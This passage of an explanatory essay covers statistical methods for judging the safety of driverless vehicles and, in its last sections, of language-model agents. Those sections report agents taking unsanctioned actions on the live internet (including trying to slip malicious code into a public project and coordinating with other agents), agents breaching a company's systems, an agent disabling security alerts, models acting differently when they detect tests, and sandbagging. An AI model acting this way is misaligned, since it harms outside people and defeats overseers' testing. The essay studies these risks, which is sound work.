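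The scores also contain almost no information about extreme values. The true value should exceed a well-calibrated expert's 95% value on average once in 20 questions, or once in every two ten-question studies. Two experts can give the same three values for a crash rate even if one thinks a rate a hundred times higher is impossible and the other gives it a 1% chance. They will get the same score, although their disagreement could decide whether the system is acceptably safe.

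Checking judgements of rare events directly would take a very long record. By the $3/r$ rule, an expert would have to give a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 3,000 separate events, and none of them could happen, to show with 95% confidence that such events are no more common than that. No group of experts could ever build up such a record for chances of one in a billion. *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, published in Resources, notes that engineering studies, unlike forecasting tournaments on current events, don't have thousands of experts and years of data for each panel.

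Experts' estimates are therefore most useful for the moderately uncertain steps in a calculation, such as the chance that a driver behind the shuttle brakes in time. They can also serve as a prior belief that analysts correct with later evidence. A panel's direct estimate of a one-in-a-billion failure rate has no comparable support, however carefully the analyst collected it.

### Hazards that nobody counted

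In an elicitation, experts answer only the questions they are asked. Choosing those questions means listing the hazards, and no formula or database can replace judgement in making that list.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated the risk that analysts had missed in several programmes. For the Space Shuttle, they compared the full recalculated risk with the risk a detailed analysis would have found without the lessons of the two accidents. For rockets, they used the fall in failure rates as engineers found and fixed problems. The table shows the ratio of the total risk to the risk from hazards that were known and properly appreciated.

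| System | Total risk ÷ risk from known hazards |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets, first flights | about 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before the Challenger flight | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket, first flights | about 3 |
| Delta rocket, first flights | about 1 |

Delta did well because it was based on an older rocket, Thor, whose early failures had already exposed many of the problems. Across all four programmes, total risk typically halved after about 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that developers of new systems add a margin to the calculated risk. This margin ranges from about equal to that risk, for a cautious project with familiar technology, to nine times as large, for a rushed project with new technology. These ratios are rough because they depend on the analysts' judgement, in hindsight, of what people should have known.

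Nuclear power is a similar case. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor years in the United States. By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor years and had three core-melt accidents, or one per 5,000 reactor years. At the predicted rate, the probability of three or more was 4%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the prediction was for American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet one. The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known kind of hazard. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, a possibility the 1975 study had not considered. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that the risk analyses of the time did not cover.

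Two teams can estimate how many hazards are missing from a list by compiling it separately. Suppose the first team lists 40 hazards for the driverless shuttle, the second lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 hazards are also 60% of all hazards, there are 50 in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing.

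This calculation assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 30 obvious hazards, which every team finds, and 40 obscure ones, of which each team finds a tenth. Each team will list 34 hazards, with about 30 in common. The same calculation then gives a total of 38 or 39, so the teams will believe they have found almost everything when they have missed 32 of 70. Two teams with the same training will also tend to miss the same hazards. When Waymo compared its test library with events from the road, a quarter of the events had no match. Such a comparison is more trustworthy because what happens on the road doesn't depend on the engineers' training.

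### Old data and incomplete arguments

Both of the hazards that destroyed shuttles were at least partly known beforehand. Engineers knew that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the solid rockets on several flights before the Challenger accident. Officials misjudged what those flights showed, treating each safe return as evidence that erosion was acceptable. On one flight, the gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. A seal in a laboratory test had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

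NASA also predicted erosion with a formula, a curve fitted to data that included some points at twice the predicted value. Statistics could describe that scatter, but someone still had to judge whether the next launch would resemble the earlier ones. The same question arises after an apparently harmless change. When NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, more debris hit the shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80% according to the hindsight estimate. A piece of foam from the tank led to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

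Safety arguments can also weaken step by step, as happened with the turbine blades in the main engines' fuel pumps. The original rule allowed a part to run for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. After blades cracked at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which removed the factor of two. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested for longer had cracks, and some later tests found them by 1,150 seconds. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Each step had a plausible justification, and Feynman granted that the last one might be right. But an assessor who saw only the current rule would not know how much of the original margin had been removed.

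Feynman found a much better practice in the same programme's checks of the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a customer would and tried to find faults. The developers treated any error this group found as very serious and traced its origin, even though it had harmed nobody. The group had found only about six such errors. Managers had begun to suggest cutting back these expensive tests after so many successes, but Feynman advised them to reduce the number of software changes instead.

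## How can the four kinds of evidence be combined?

Tests, simulation and expert judgement can give an assessor some confidence in a system before it carries passengers, and safe operation can then add to that confidence. Bayes' rule combines the earlier confidence with the operating record, but it needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify that much detail. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% sure that a failure rate is below some target without knowing how to spread the other 10% over the higher rates.

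Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of prior beliefs. The assessor uses the complete prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit the statement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They argued that a safety claim is rarely certain, and that expert judgement will therefore remain part of safety cases.

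### One belief and a clean record

Suppose an assessor is confident to degree $q$ that the failure rate per mile is at most $e$, and wants to claim that it is no higher than some larger rate $p$. The least favourable prior puts $q$ exactly on $e$, because a good system with that rate is less likely to produce a clean record than any better one. It puts the remaining $1-q$ just above $p$. A much worse system would probably have failed during the test, so the hardest one to rule out is one that only just misses the claim. After $n$ miles without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

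$$\text{confidence} \ge \frac{q(1-e)^n}{q(1-e)^n + (1-q)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to driverless cars. Take the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as $p$, and suppose the developer aimed for a car ten times safer, so that $e$ is a tenth of $p$. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

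$$n \approx \frac{\ln\left(19\,(1-q)/q\right)}{p-e}$$

| Confidence beforehand that the car is ten times safer than people | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is as safe as people |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 92% | 51 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row needs no miles because anyone who is 95% sure that the car is ten times safer than human drivers is already at least 95% sure that it is as safe as they are. RAND's method uses no prior belief and requires 275 million miles. The conservative method requires fewer if $q$ is above 56% and more if it is lower. Zhao and colleagues assumed a goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers, and found that 69 million miles were enough with 90% prior confidence in that goal and 476 million with 10%.

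The method cannot support a claim of a rate below $e$, however long the clean record. The assessor's belief does not specify how the 90% is spread over the rates up to $e$, so the least favourable prior puts all of it at $e$.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst-case prior for one question can be far too optimistic for another. Suppose the car has driven a million miles without a death and $q$ is 90%. The prior in the formula implies an average death rate of about a fifth of the human one. But another prior with the same $q$ could put the remaining 10% on a rate of one death per million miles, and a car with that rate would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. With that prior, the average rate is nearly four times the human one. An assessor who wants to predict deaths therefore has to search for the worst prior again, because confidence that the rate is within a limit doesn't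 restrict how far above the limit it could be.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

The formula's result is only as reliable as the estimate of $q$. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved to be free of safety faults after long use. By Laplace's rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, a method that has worked on all eight earlier projects has a 90% chance of working again. This calculation requires knowing that the method worked each time. Showing with 95% confidence that one earlier car design was ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, about ten times as many as Waymo has driven without a driver, and no developer of driverless cars has shown this for even one design.

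A more promising source is a safety subsystem, a simple part of the car that monitors the main software and stops the vehicle if something goes wrong. Engineers can build it without machine learning and verify it by traditional methods. If it works, the car can be much safer than it would be with its driving software alone. Verification can show that a subsystem does what its designers specified, but someone still has to judge whether they specified the right thing. The Cruise car, for example, dragged a woman along the street while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to get it safely out of traffic.

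Simulated driving without failures can also raise $q$, to the extent that the simulation is credible, and a panel of experts can estimate $q$ directly. The experts must not know the road record, or the formula would count the same miles twice.

All these assessments can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the examples of the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, which both went through thorough and costly safety assessments before they began operating. Such cases make it hard to defend a $q$ of 99% for a new kind of machine.

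### When the record contains a failure

A death changes the least favourable prior. Among good cars, a clean record is least likely at $e$, but a death is least likely at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, so $q$ moves from $e$ down to that rate. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death per $10^{15}$ miles, reasoning that even a perfect driver's car can burst a tyre. A death would be so unlikely at that rate that it is strong evidence for the other possibility, a car just worse than the claim.

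With $q$ at 90%, a single death raises the requirement in the example from 76 million miles to about 1.56 billion, compared with 435 million by RAND's method. For RAND's case of a car 20% safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues assumed 43 deaths on the road. The conservative method then requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by RAND's.

These figures depend on the floor, which nobody can measure. If it were one death per $10^{12}$ miles, the 1.56 billion would fall to about 920 million. If it were zero, no amount of driving could offset a death. The method is most useful when the record contains no deaths. After a death, an assessor will usually learn more from an investigation of the cause than from the formula.

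The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that decides many times per journey whether to let the driving software continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference as long as there are no failures.

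After one failure, recording which kind of failure it was can greatly change how much confidence an assessor can guarantee. If the monitor missed a danger, and the assessor can't exclude the possibility that a good monitor practically never does, the miss is overwhelming evidence that this monitor is not a good one. The guaranteed confidence then drops to zero permanently. Confidence can recover if experience with similar monitors shows that even good ones occasionally fail in each way. In one case, recovery took about 10 trillion further decisions without a failure, roughly a thousand times the number calculated from a coarse log that didn't separate the kinds of failure.

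An assessor with the coarse log would have been too optimistic even after choosing the least favourable prior, because the guarantee covers only the evidence and the statistical model used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad suggest that, if the log records two failures of unknown type, the assessor should work out the confidence for two misses, for two false alarms and for one of each, and use the lowest. This is safe but can be very harsh, so recording the type of each failure is much better.

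### When tests resemble each other

The formula treats every mile or test as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, asked what happens if the assessor isn't sure the trials are independent. They used a model with two unknowns, the overall chance $x$ that a test fails and the chance $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent when $\lambda$ equals $x$, and failures cluster when $\lambda$ is larger.

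In the extreme case, $\lambda$ is 1, and the system either passes or fails every test in a run, depending on the conditions that day. Ten thousand passes in a row are then no more informative than one. A bad system of this kind is almost as likely to pass a million tests in a row as to pass one, whereas even a good system with independent failures will eventually fail a test. A very long run without failures therefore begins to favour the explanation that the system is bad and its failures occur together.

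In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% sure that a protection system fails in no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails in no more than one in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also sees a 10% chance that failures cluster. By their formula, confidence in the claim rises from 75% to a peak of about 84% after 26,000 tests without a failure, then falls to 73% after 100,000 and keeps falling. If the assessor were certain that failures were independent, confidence would approach 100%.

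Confidence need not decline if the system is simple enough that it might contain no faults, as with some reactor protection software. A faultless system never fails, so a long clean run is as likely from it as from a system whose failures cluster. If the assessor is 70% sure that the system is faultless and again gives clustering 10%, confidence levels off at 87.5%. A few isolated failures can also prevent the decline. A failure followed at once by a success shows that failures don't always cluster, so more testing can then raise confidence towards certainty.

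Their earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), is more reassuring about short test runs, where assuming independence makes little difference. The sensible response to the result is to change the tests rather than run fewer of them. An assessor who suspects that the tests are too easy, or that the test oracle misses failures, will learn more from a hundred tests with new conditions and a new oracle than from another million of the same kind.

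### A new city, a new season or a simulator

A developer with a clean record in one city will want to use that record as evidence of safety in the next. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to this case by adding a second belief, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe in the new city as in the old one. They assumed the car had driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city, which had been enough for 95% confidence there.

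| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car | Further miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The same table applies to a new version of the software in the same city. The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles needed in the first city because the assessor began with a 90% belief in the car's safety there, but has only the 80% comparison for the second city. An assessor with direct grounds for confidence in the second city should use those as well.

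The formula can also describe simulation, with the simulator as the first city. The second belief is then that the road is no more dangerous for the car than the simulator, which a credibility assessment is meant to establish. At 80% confidence in this, more simulated miles help very little. The road miles still needed never fall below about 160 million, and they rise to about 260 million if the car completes 10 billion simulated miles without a death, because such a record makes it more likely that the simulator is too easy. The developer would gain far more by raising the 80% confidence with track tests that check the simulator.

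In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that stays in one city as winter turns to summer. In their example, 14% of situations are hazardous in winter and 9% in summer, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assumed 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. The safety claim they examined was a limit of one failure in 1,000 situations.

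They report that 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer. With 200 summer situations already on record, the winter record raised confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, but further winter driving added almost nothing. The exact values deserve some caution, because the basic formula gives 0.827 rather than 0.844 for the 200 summer situations alone. The general result still agrees with that of Zhao and colleagues, who also found that an old record adds some confidence but that the gain soon levels off.

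### Earning confidence in stages

None of these calculations helps a developer who needs 76 million miles and has 100,000. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) proposed that such a developer deploy in stages, keeping the risk of each stage acceptably low and using its safe completion to justify a larger one. Deployment can then begin before the developer has proved that the system meets the final safety target.

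Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the driverless shuttle's injury rate is low enough to ignore over the next few stages, and knows nothing about the other 10%. The chance of an injury in the first stage could be as high as 10%, so the firm might keep that stage short and put an attendant on board. Once it is over, the conservative method looks for the most worrying rate that a bad shuttle could have. The rate has to be high enough to threaten the next stage but low enough for the shuttle to have plausibly escaped so far. If $s$ is the chance that a bad shuttle would have come through the past miles, and the next stage is $k$ times as long as all of them together, then

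$$\text{risk of an injury in the next stage} = \frac{0.1\, s\,(1 - s^k)}{0.9 + 0.1\, s}$$

The largest value of this expression is 2.6% when the next stage is as long as all past driving, and 0.4% when it is a tenth as long. This maximum depends only on the ratio of the next stage's length to the miles already driven. After 10,000 miles without an injury, the firm can drive 10,000 more at a risk of at most 2.6%, then 20,000 more with the same limit if there is still no injury, and so on. Seven doublings would take it past a million miles. The risk of an injury over all the stages together can't exceed 10%, because only a bad shuttle causes injuries.

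The calculation for staged deployment helps explain why careful developers already expand in stages. It also shows the danger of growing too fast, since the risk can reach 7.3% if the next stage involves ten times as much driving as all the previous stages combined. But the calculation assumes that later stages resemble earlier ones, which is rarely true. Waymo's cars had a good record on city streets but later drove into closed construction zones on freeways. When a stage adds new roads or new software, the earlier record can therefore count only partly as evidence of its safety, as in the two-city calculation. The firm must also learn of injuries quickly enough to stop before the next stage.

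### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers often support one claim with two or more separate lines of argument, known as legs. For the shuttle, one leg might consist of track trials and simulation, and the other of supervised operation on the loop. Engineers hope that if one leg proves unsound, the other will still support the claim.

Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance of an error that would invalidate the first leg and a 5% chance of one that would invalidate the second. If the errors are independent, the chance that both legs are unsound is 0.5%, so the second leg reduces the doubt from 10% to 0.5%. Now suppose that both legs rest on the same assumption, which has a 4% chance of being false, and that the 10% and the 5% each include this 4%. If the other errors are still independent, the chance that both legs are unsound is about 4.1%, about eight times as high. The second leg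 still helps, but most of the remaining doubt is about the shared assumption, and a third leg built on it would barely reduce that doubt.

Independence is as hard to confirm here as it was for the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli considered. Assessors don't have a long series of safety cases in which to count how often two legs failed together, but they can write down the assumptions of each leg and look for any that appear more than once. The shuttle's track trials, its simulations and the experts' risk estimates all start from the list of hazards. If nobody thought of a delivery robot blocking the shuttle's path, all three are wrong, even if they agree. The operating record doesn't depend on the list, so it is the most valuable evidence to combine with them. However, it shares other assumptions with the trials, such as that the software hasn't changed and that somebody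 notices every failure.

A second leg can also be useful if it supports only a weaker claim. In slides for a workshop in June 2025, Strigini (2025) imagines a system whose designers claim a failure probability of one in 10 million. If there is a 10% chance that their argument is wrong, and the true figure is then one in 100, the overall probability of failure is

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

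This total is 10,000 times the claimed value, and almost all of it comes from the doubt about the main argument, so making the main claim ten times stricter would barely change it. If other evidence shows that the failure probability would be at most one in 10,000 even if the main argument did not hold, the total falls a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. Strigini calls this a backup claim and says that safety analyses often contain the material for one but leave it unused. That is understandable, because a backup would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

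### How regulators and developers divide the work

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 follow the same logic without the formulas. Manufacturers have to collect several kinds of evidence, known as pillars, each of which covers a gap left by others, but they don't have to calculate a combined probability.

| Pillar | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the manufacturer's safety management | Whether the company looks for hazards, corrects them and controls changes | How the vehicle behaves |
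| Simulation | Behaviour in very many variations of known situations | Whether the simulator is accurate |
| Track tests | Behaviour of the real vehicle in staged hazards, and the simulator's accuracy there | How often the hazards occur |
| Road tests | Behaviour in traffic that nobody staged | Very rare events |
| Monitoring in service | The actual failure rate, and hazards missing from the list | Anything before the decision to deploy |

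Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that the audits cover the vehicle's whole life and that some have to be external. The audits come closest of anything in the rules to evidence for $q$, because a company's methods give some information about a system that has hardly driven yet. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the automated system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the vehicle has to store safety-relevant data. The stored data matter for the methods above, which can give badly wrong results when failures are missing from the record or lack detail.

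The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum passed identical rules in two votes. Members of a 1958 agreement, including Japan, Britain and EU countries, will accept vehicles approved in one another's territory. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. WAM gave roughly one month for the rules to enter into force, but the secretary of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP that he expected this in January 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

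That caution seems right, because the pillars are not independent. A manufacturer may use the same list of situations for its simulations and its track tests, and the same company runs the tests, writes the safety case and reports the failures. External audits and monitoring reduce this dependence but don't remove it.

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether a release is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision as an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment. The criteria cover whether the system meets its stated requirements, performs well in the place and use intended, reduces known risks, and has monitoring to catch new ones. In a passage quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), the company says that no single metric or method is enough and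 that it combines qualitative and quantitative signals. The results of the assessment become part of a wider safety case, which also contains evidence about the company's processes.

The collision-avoidance tests are one kind of evidence used in such a decision. Kusano and colleagues explain that, before a release in a new area, Waymo's engineers also assess how the area differs from earlier ones and which test cases they carried over or created for it. They use judgement to answer the question that the two-city formula answers with a probability. After deployment, Waymo checks whether the cars achieve the performance on which it based its approval. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness, so the company's criteria are not an industry standard.

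*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), from the consultancy Edge Case Research, is a more general template. Its three parts are a trustworthy organisation, a safe design, and a proper response to hazards discovered in operation. It attaches measurable indicators to the claims in the safety case. Leading indicators, such as how often the vehicle's perception fails, are available early. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, measure harm directly but take a long time to accumulate. All indicators must be within their limits when the vehicle goes into service, although there is too little data by then to be confident about the lagging ones. If an indicator later crosses its limit, the developer has to find out which claim was false and may have to ground the fleet.

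This guards against an error that a single confidence figure can hide. A fleet may have no deaths while its perception failures rise month after month, and the formula for a clean record would still produce increasing confidence. Wagner and Carlan also reject the argument that a developer can set a low standard at launch because later updates will correct the faults. Staged deployment could tempt a firm to rely on this argument, since it allows the firm to start with moderate confidence.

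### Objections to a number for confidence

In slides, Strigini (2023) reports that experts and lay people will often accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but are uneasy about putting a further probability on that probability. He thinks the distinction between the two probabilities is often an illusion. A passenger on the shuttle faces a single risk of injury, whether it comes from chance events on the road or from the possibility that the assessors were wrong. Strigini's calculation with the 10% doubt shows how a safety case can understate that risk by reporting only the part that comes from chance events.

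In practice, people may adjust $q$ to get the answer they want. The car in the example needs 76 million miles of driving if $q$ is 90%, but only 20 million if it is 94%, so a developer under commercial pressure could avoid 56 million miles by finding a slightly more optimistic expert. Scoring the experts would not prevent this, because it would take about 150 calibration questions to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing an expert who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 94% of the time. Strigini himself suggests that keeping doubts about the argument separate from the calculated failure rate may benefit society by preventing some kinds of corruption of the process.

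Reporting only the number can also hide the reasons for it. An assessor may be only 90% sure because of one worry, such as the sensors failing in wet snow. An afternoon of tests in wet snow might settle this, whereas 76 million miles of driving in Arizona would not. Engineers would find that this test was needed by working through the defeaters one by one, but not from the 90% alone.

*CUBICS*, a method published in August 2026, is designed to keep more of this information. It estimates failure probabilities separately for each kind of situation, using tests, field data and near misses. It uses subjective logic, a form of probability in which belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. In the usual version, 98 successes and no failures give a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02, while no tests at all give an uncertainty of 1. An assessor can therefore see which situations lack evidence.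 But someone still has to decide how much a near miss counts compared with a crash, and a developer could adjust that weight just as easily as $q$.

These objections are strong against using 95% as a pass mark but much weaker against running the calculation in reverse. If a developer has driven 20 million miles without a death and claims with 95% confidence that its car is as safe as a human driver, the formula shows that it must have been about 94% sure beforehand that the car was ten times safer. A regulator can then ask for the evidence behind that earlier belief, which can't include the 20 million miles.

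## Do these methods work for AI agents built on language models?

An AI agent's developer would find it hard to supply the evidence behind such an earlier belief. An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor so it can carry out long tasks by itself. Safety cases for these systems are new, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them nascent.

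Even the unit of exposure is unsettled. A developer can count an agent's answers, actions or completed tasks, and the choice greatly affects the measured rate of harm. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm and a task takes 1,000 actions, about 1% of tasks cause harm. OpenAI points out in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that models built for long tasks have more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

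### Incidents without exposure

By October 2025, the public AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why such counts don't measure risk. The number of reports depends on how often a use causes harm, how much people use the system, and how likely somebody is to report the harm. If reports triple while use grows fivefold and reporting habits stay the same, harm per use has fallen by 40%.

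Driverless cars are the exception in having public records of use, because California makes companies report miles as well as collisions. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues had to estimate how much the tools were used from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They halved each bookmark's weight every two years. A bookmark is poor evidence of how often anyone uses a program. The companies that run language models know how much people use them, but outsiders usually don't, and judging the models without that figure is like judging Cruise's cars without their mileage.

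Language models also change faster than incident records are updated. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied four successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 spanning about seven months. In the incident database, driverless-car incidents were reported after an average of 170 days. With a similar delay, a typical report about a language model would arrive after a newer version had come out.

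All users of a version run copies of the same model, so one fault can cause failures in thousands of places on the same day. This happened on a small scale when several Waymo cars drove into construction zones. A car company can correct its whole fleet and keep driving on the same roads, but an agent's users may have moved on to new kinds of task by the time the developer has corrected the fault.

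Real use is still the best way to find hazards that nobody listed. During limited internal use of a model for long tasks, OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes another case that a tester would be unlikely to write in advance. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

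### What ten thousand clean trials allow

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a harmful action. By the $3/r$ rule, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A rate at that limit would still mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To show that a billion uses would cause fewer than one failure on average, the developer would need about 3 billion trials without a harmful action.

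That number is less impractical than it would be for a car, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. But each trial needs a realistic task and a test oracle that detects harmful actions, and the oracle is often another language model that makes mistakes.

The rule also assumes that tests are drawn at random from the operational profile. But as Williams and colleagues note, most safety tests of language models use prompts that someone wrote or selected because they are likely to cause failures. Some users also want the model to misbehave and will try something else when an attempt fails, so no fixed distribution describes what they will do.

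### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

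AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The exact 95% intervals are wide.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% (10.0% to 36.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% (0.1% to 14.9%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8.0%) |
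| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% (4.0% to 14.6%) |

These intervals are too narrow because they treat the runs as independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

The 8.2% figure is also not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The rate in deployment depends on how often such conditions arise and how often the filters would stop the agent.

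If one real task in 100,000 puts an agent in a similar position and the filters stop nine in ten harmful attempts, the test result implies about 80 incidents per billion tasks. If one task in 1,000 does so and the filters stop only half of the attempts, it implies about 41,000. The 122 runs don't show which pair of assumptions is closer to the truth, and AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

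The runs are strong evidence for a more limited conclusion, that these models can deceive outsiders without being asked to. They would be a rebutting defeater for a safety case that claimed this never happens, just as a video of the shuttle failing to brake for a child would be for a claim that it always brakes for pedestrians.

Testing agents can also harm people or systems outside the test, a risk that closed-track tests with soft mannequins do not carry. AISI found no evidence that its runs had harmed anyone. But in the same month, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

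### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a car, which behaves the same way whether or not its engineers are watching, a language model can recognise from the details of a task that someone is testing it, and may then act differently. Developers call this evaluation awareness.

Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published the newest measurements on 3 November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the main figures. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

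All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it detects that it is being checked. The purpose the model attributed to the test seems to have mattered most. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly identified the test as being about warnings. The rate was 22.8% when it misidentified the test as being about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

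Tests can also understate the failure rate. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the parts of a model's reasoning that referred to being tested, and covert behaviour increased. Awareness of the test had made that model look safer than it was. Testers could correct for the error if tests always exaggerated or always understated the failure rate, but evidently they can do either.

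If a model can detect that it is being tested, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and more trials cannot fix this. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, and it detects all but ten of 10,000 trials. Only those ten are evidence of how it behaves when it does not detect a test, so a record with no failures puts the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation at 26% instead of 0.03%. In Salako and Zhao's terms, the trials are almost perfectly correlated.

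The tester also can't simply count the trials that the model didn't recognise as tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Sandbagging would affect arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm.

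Developers respond by making tests more realistic, for example by building them from transcripts of real work. But OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may recognise a test environment as artificial even if the current one does not, so developers have to keep checking whether results still carry over to real use. In OpenAI's study of warnings, models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so a test can help to choose between two models even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both.

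### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A different approach tries to learn more from each trial. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A tester learns little from seeing one harmless answer, but the elicitation probability shows how close the query came to producing a failure, much as the time to collision does for a near miss on the road.

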